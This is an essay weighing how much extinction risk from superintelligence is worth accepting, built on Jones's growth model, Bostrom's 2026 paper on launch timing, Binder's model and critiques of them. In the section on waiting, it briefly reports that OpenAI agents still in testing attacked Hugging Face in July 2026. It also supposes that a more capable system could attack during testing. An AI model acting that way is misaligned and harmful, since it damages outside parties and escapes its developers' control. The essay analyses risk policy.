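Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Suppose the future is worth *U*₀ without the AI and *U*₁ if the AI succeeds. If there is a chance δ that it kills everyone, using it is worthwhile when (1 − δ)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

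δ = 1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁

To compare lives with income, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He discounts each later year by 2%, half for the chance of dying and half for a preference for the near future.

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. A year of life is then worth 6 today and 6 + *gt* after *t* years of growth at rate *g*. Adding up all future years gives

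*U* = 6 / 0.02 + *g* / 0.02²

This comes to 350 when growth is 2% and 550 when it is 10%, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 350/550, or about 36%. Jones gives 35% because in his version extra consumption loses value very slightly faster.

Economists often assume that it loses value much faster. In one common version, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption raises the value from 6 to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The total is now

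*U* = 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + *g*)

or 325 with slow growth and about 342 with fast growth. The largest acceptable risk falls to 4.9%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher incomes do. If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The discount falls to 1.5%, the successful future is worth about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because Jones measures them in the same units as the lives at risk.

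His results for three values of γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value, are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With the γ of 1.5 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the same calculation gives about 10% for faster growth alone. The answer thus ranges from 2% to 35% depending on γ. Economists estimate γ from people's choices about ordinary changes in income, which may be a poor guide to growth of 10% a year.

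Jones also considers people who discount the future less. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, discounting less lowers the extinction risk they would accept from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what they value. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, partly because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

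### Whose lives count

Jones counts people who have not been born yet. On a total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whoever enjoys it. On a person-affecting view, effects count only if they fall on people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, human extinction would be terrible because about eight billion people would die, but the absence of their descendants would not make it worse.

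Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a person-affecting view by arguing that a drowning stranger has a complaint against anyone who fails to help, whereas happy people who are never created cannot complain. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* points out that intuitions support both sides, since future lives could contain all the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable.

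Person-affecting views also have difficulty with the distant future. The pace of discovery affects where people work and whom they meet, so within a few generations it changes who is born. If a reckless experiment today left the world poisoned in 2300, most people alive then would never have existed had the experiment not happened. A strict defender of a person-affecting view would struggle to say whom the experiment had harmed.

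In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom worked out what the total view implies about delay. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time. A delay of a few decades loses very little by comparison. On the experts' forecasts, Clancy's calculation comes out against faster science once the future is valued at more than about a century of present welfare, and a billion-year future would be worth vastly more than that.

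### Where the 97% comes from

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does the calculation for people alive now and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He had already observed that a person-affecting view favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book.

World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He then supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. With a death rate of about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

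(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* can be as high as 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The figure also depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a 3% annual discount, Bostrom's formulas give a cut-off of about 44%.

He assumes that additional years become less valuable as a life gets longer, because few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. This assumption makes less difference at the setting he chooses, lowering the cut-off in the simple calculation above only from 97% to about 93%.

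### How long to wait

People need not choose between launching now and never launching. Safety research may lower the risk each year, but some of the people alive today will die while they wait. In Bostrom's model, an average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch. Ignoring the tiny death rate after a successful launch, waiting is worthwhile as long as

*r* × *p* > 2.5% × (1 − *p*)

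where *p* is the current risk of launching and *r* is the yearly rate at which research reduces it. The left side is how much safer the launch becomes in a year. The right side is the chance that someone dies in that year whom a launch would have saved.

If *p* is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk. The loss from the delay is equivalent to 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If *p* falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, the first year of waiting removes half a point for the same loss, so it is better to launch at once.

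Some of these waits appear in the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the rest follow from its formulas:

| Risk at the start | Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait, no discounting | With a 3% discount | With a 3% discount and life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
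| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. Assuming that life will be much better after the launch shortens the wait. Diminishing value lengthens it again, though rarely enough to change the overall pattern.

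Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary over time. He expects it to go fastest once researchers have a system ready to launch, because they can test that system and use it in their research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. In most of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier stages to reach this period of rapid progress sooner.

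Nobody has measured how large this burst of safety progress would be. The advice also assumes that the main danger comes from launching the system. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. If a much more capable system attacked during testing, a pause before full deployment would come too late.

Organising the pause would also be difficult. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks that company is only a few months ahead, so this pause might be shorter than his model suggests. He also worries that a government ban could become permanent or push the work into military programmes.

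### The same odds with future generations included

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk that launching AGI destroys humanity against the risk that something else does so in the meantime. Suppose this background risk is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is just under 1%. In Bostrom's model without discounting, someone who cares only about existing people should launch after about nine years, when launching would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone.

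Both people have the probabilities right. The first loses very little by waiting, because later generations can enjoy the benefits, while the second loses 2.5% of the beneficiaries every year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole, and expects selfish decision-makers to accept much higher risks.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

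Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work a "deniability clause". Readers may take Bostrom's advice as a case for rushing, but if anyone objects that it is reckless, he can reply that it only follows from one moral view.

Häggström also thinks the paper misrepresents what people want. He guesses, without survey evidence, that an average person asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of the apocalypse in return for a very long life would find the question absurd. Bostrom allows for concern about relatives, but argues that caring about grandchildren favours delay while caring about elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this still omits people who are not yet born, whom he also cares about.

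In a 2019 study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most people did not initially judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors, but most did after the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. People's concern for future generations seems real but depends on what they have in mind when they answer.

On the online forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, one reader pointed out that the simple model does not distinguish between a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certain death of 97% of people. Under the model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would therefore be as good as the gamble. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the killing, because the survivors could have descendants. The reader argued that since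 the killing is plainly monstrous, the gamble must be too.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows when life expectancy would rise, not when a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some egalitarians object to such unequal outcomes. His reply deals with the 97% figure, but his more elaborate models can also support launching at a high risk, such as the 19% above.

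The same reader also calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from nine years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls by about two-thirds, from 19% to about 6%.

Several readers wanted Bostrom to consider how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting much longer, and he models one, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

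His general reply was that the paper is not an all-things-considered verdict. He said the person-affecting view might form one part of a more plausible view, but he would not argue that it is correct. He compared this to a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories have seats and must reach a compromise. He also conceded that people may well quote the paper as though he endorsed its conclusions.

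The reader's 10% adjustment shows how sensitive the results are to the paper's perspective, so the advice to move quickly is a poor guide for anybody who gives future generations more than a little weight. The paper does state its perspective openly, and working out what one theory implies is normal and useful work in philosophy.

### Who may impose the risk

Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Unlike a surgical patient, who decides about their own life, a company that launches a dangerous system decides for everyone. When a LessWrong reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that patients also need to understand the trade-offs before they decide. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal, so it is worth knowing which way to nudge it.

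Societies impose some risks without asking everyone. Airliners fly over houses, for example, but the chance that one will hit any particular house is tiny, and most of the people below benefit from air travel. The airline also has to pay for any damage, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

Häggström asks for majority consent, which would be much better than a decision by a few executives. But children and future people cannot vote, and those who voted against the risk would die with everyone else if the launch proved fatal. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients whom a successful launch would have cured. Many people think killing is worse than letting someone die, and by that standard a fatal launch is worse than a delay in which disease kills the same number of people. Bostrom's distinction between a lottery of death and technological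 progress may therefore count against him, since launching a system known to be dangerous is also an action.

The gains and dangers would also fall unequally. In the 50% example, someone with five years to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 13 years. When γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that a person with half the average American consumption should accept a 10% risk of extinction for faster growth, while a person with twice the average should accept only 2.4%. The best launch date moves earlier if policy gives priority to the worst off, a case Bostrom considers.

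Giving priority to people who have not yet lived a full life of about 70 years would favor a later date. Bostrom rejects this priority, partly because old people often value further life highly. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

His argument on behalf of the poor and sick also assumes that they would receive the benefits. If only a tenth of people gained the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the launch would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%, but nine people in ten would face the danger without gaining any extra life.

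Maximising expected value may be the wrong rule when a loss is irreversible. Suppose humanity can repeatedly take a gamble that has a 5% chance of causing extinction and otherwise doubles the value of the future. Each gamble multiplies the expected value by 1.9, so someone following this rule would always take the next one. But the chance of survival is 36% after 20 gambles and 0.6% after 100. The expected value keeps rising because the value of the future if humanity survives grows faster than the chance of survival falls.

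If there is a limit to how good the future can be, as in Jones's model when γ is above 1, the doublings eventually stop and there is no longer a reason to gamble. The total view can lead to equally extreme conclusions in favour of caution. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this literally, and thinks the remark applies even more strongly to the 2026 paper.

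A government could set a maximum risk of extinction and choose the best option below it. The maximum could not be zero, because stopping discovery also carries some risk. The limit would be partly arbitrary, and it would have to cover all such decisions together, since 50 separate decisions that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe carry a 39% risk together. But it would prevent a very large imagined benefit from justifying almost any danger.

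If people agree on the probabilities, their choice of speed depends on values such as these:

| Question | Favours speed | Favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does extra income lose value? | Slowly | Quickly, unless discovery also lengthens lives |
| Whose lives count? | Only those of existing people | Those of future generations too |
| How much do distant years of one's own life count? | Almost as much as the next few | Much less, unless life will be far better |
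| Who has priority? | The old, the sick and the poor | People who have not yet had a full life |
| Who must agree? | Whoever is able to launch | At least a majority of those at risk |
| What is the rule for irreversible loss? | Highest expected value | A limit on the total risk |
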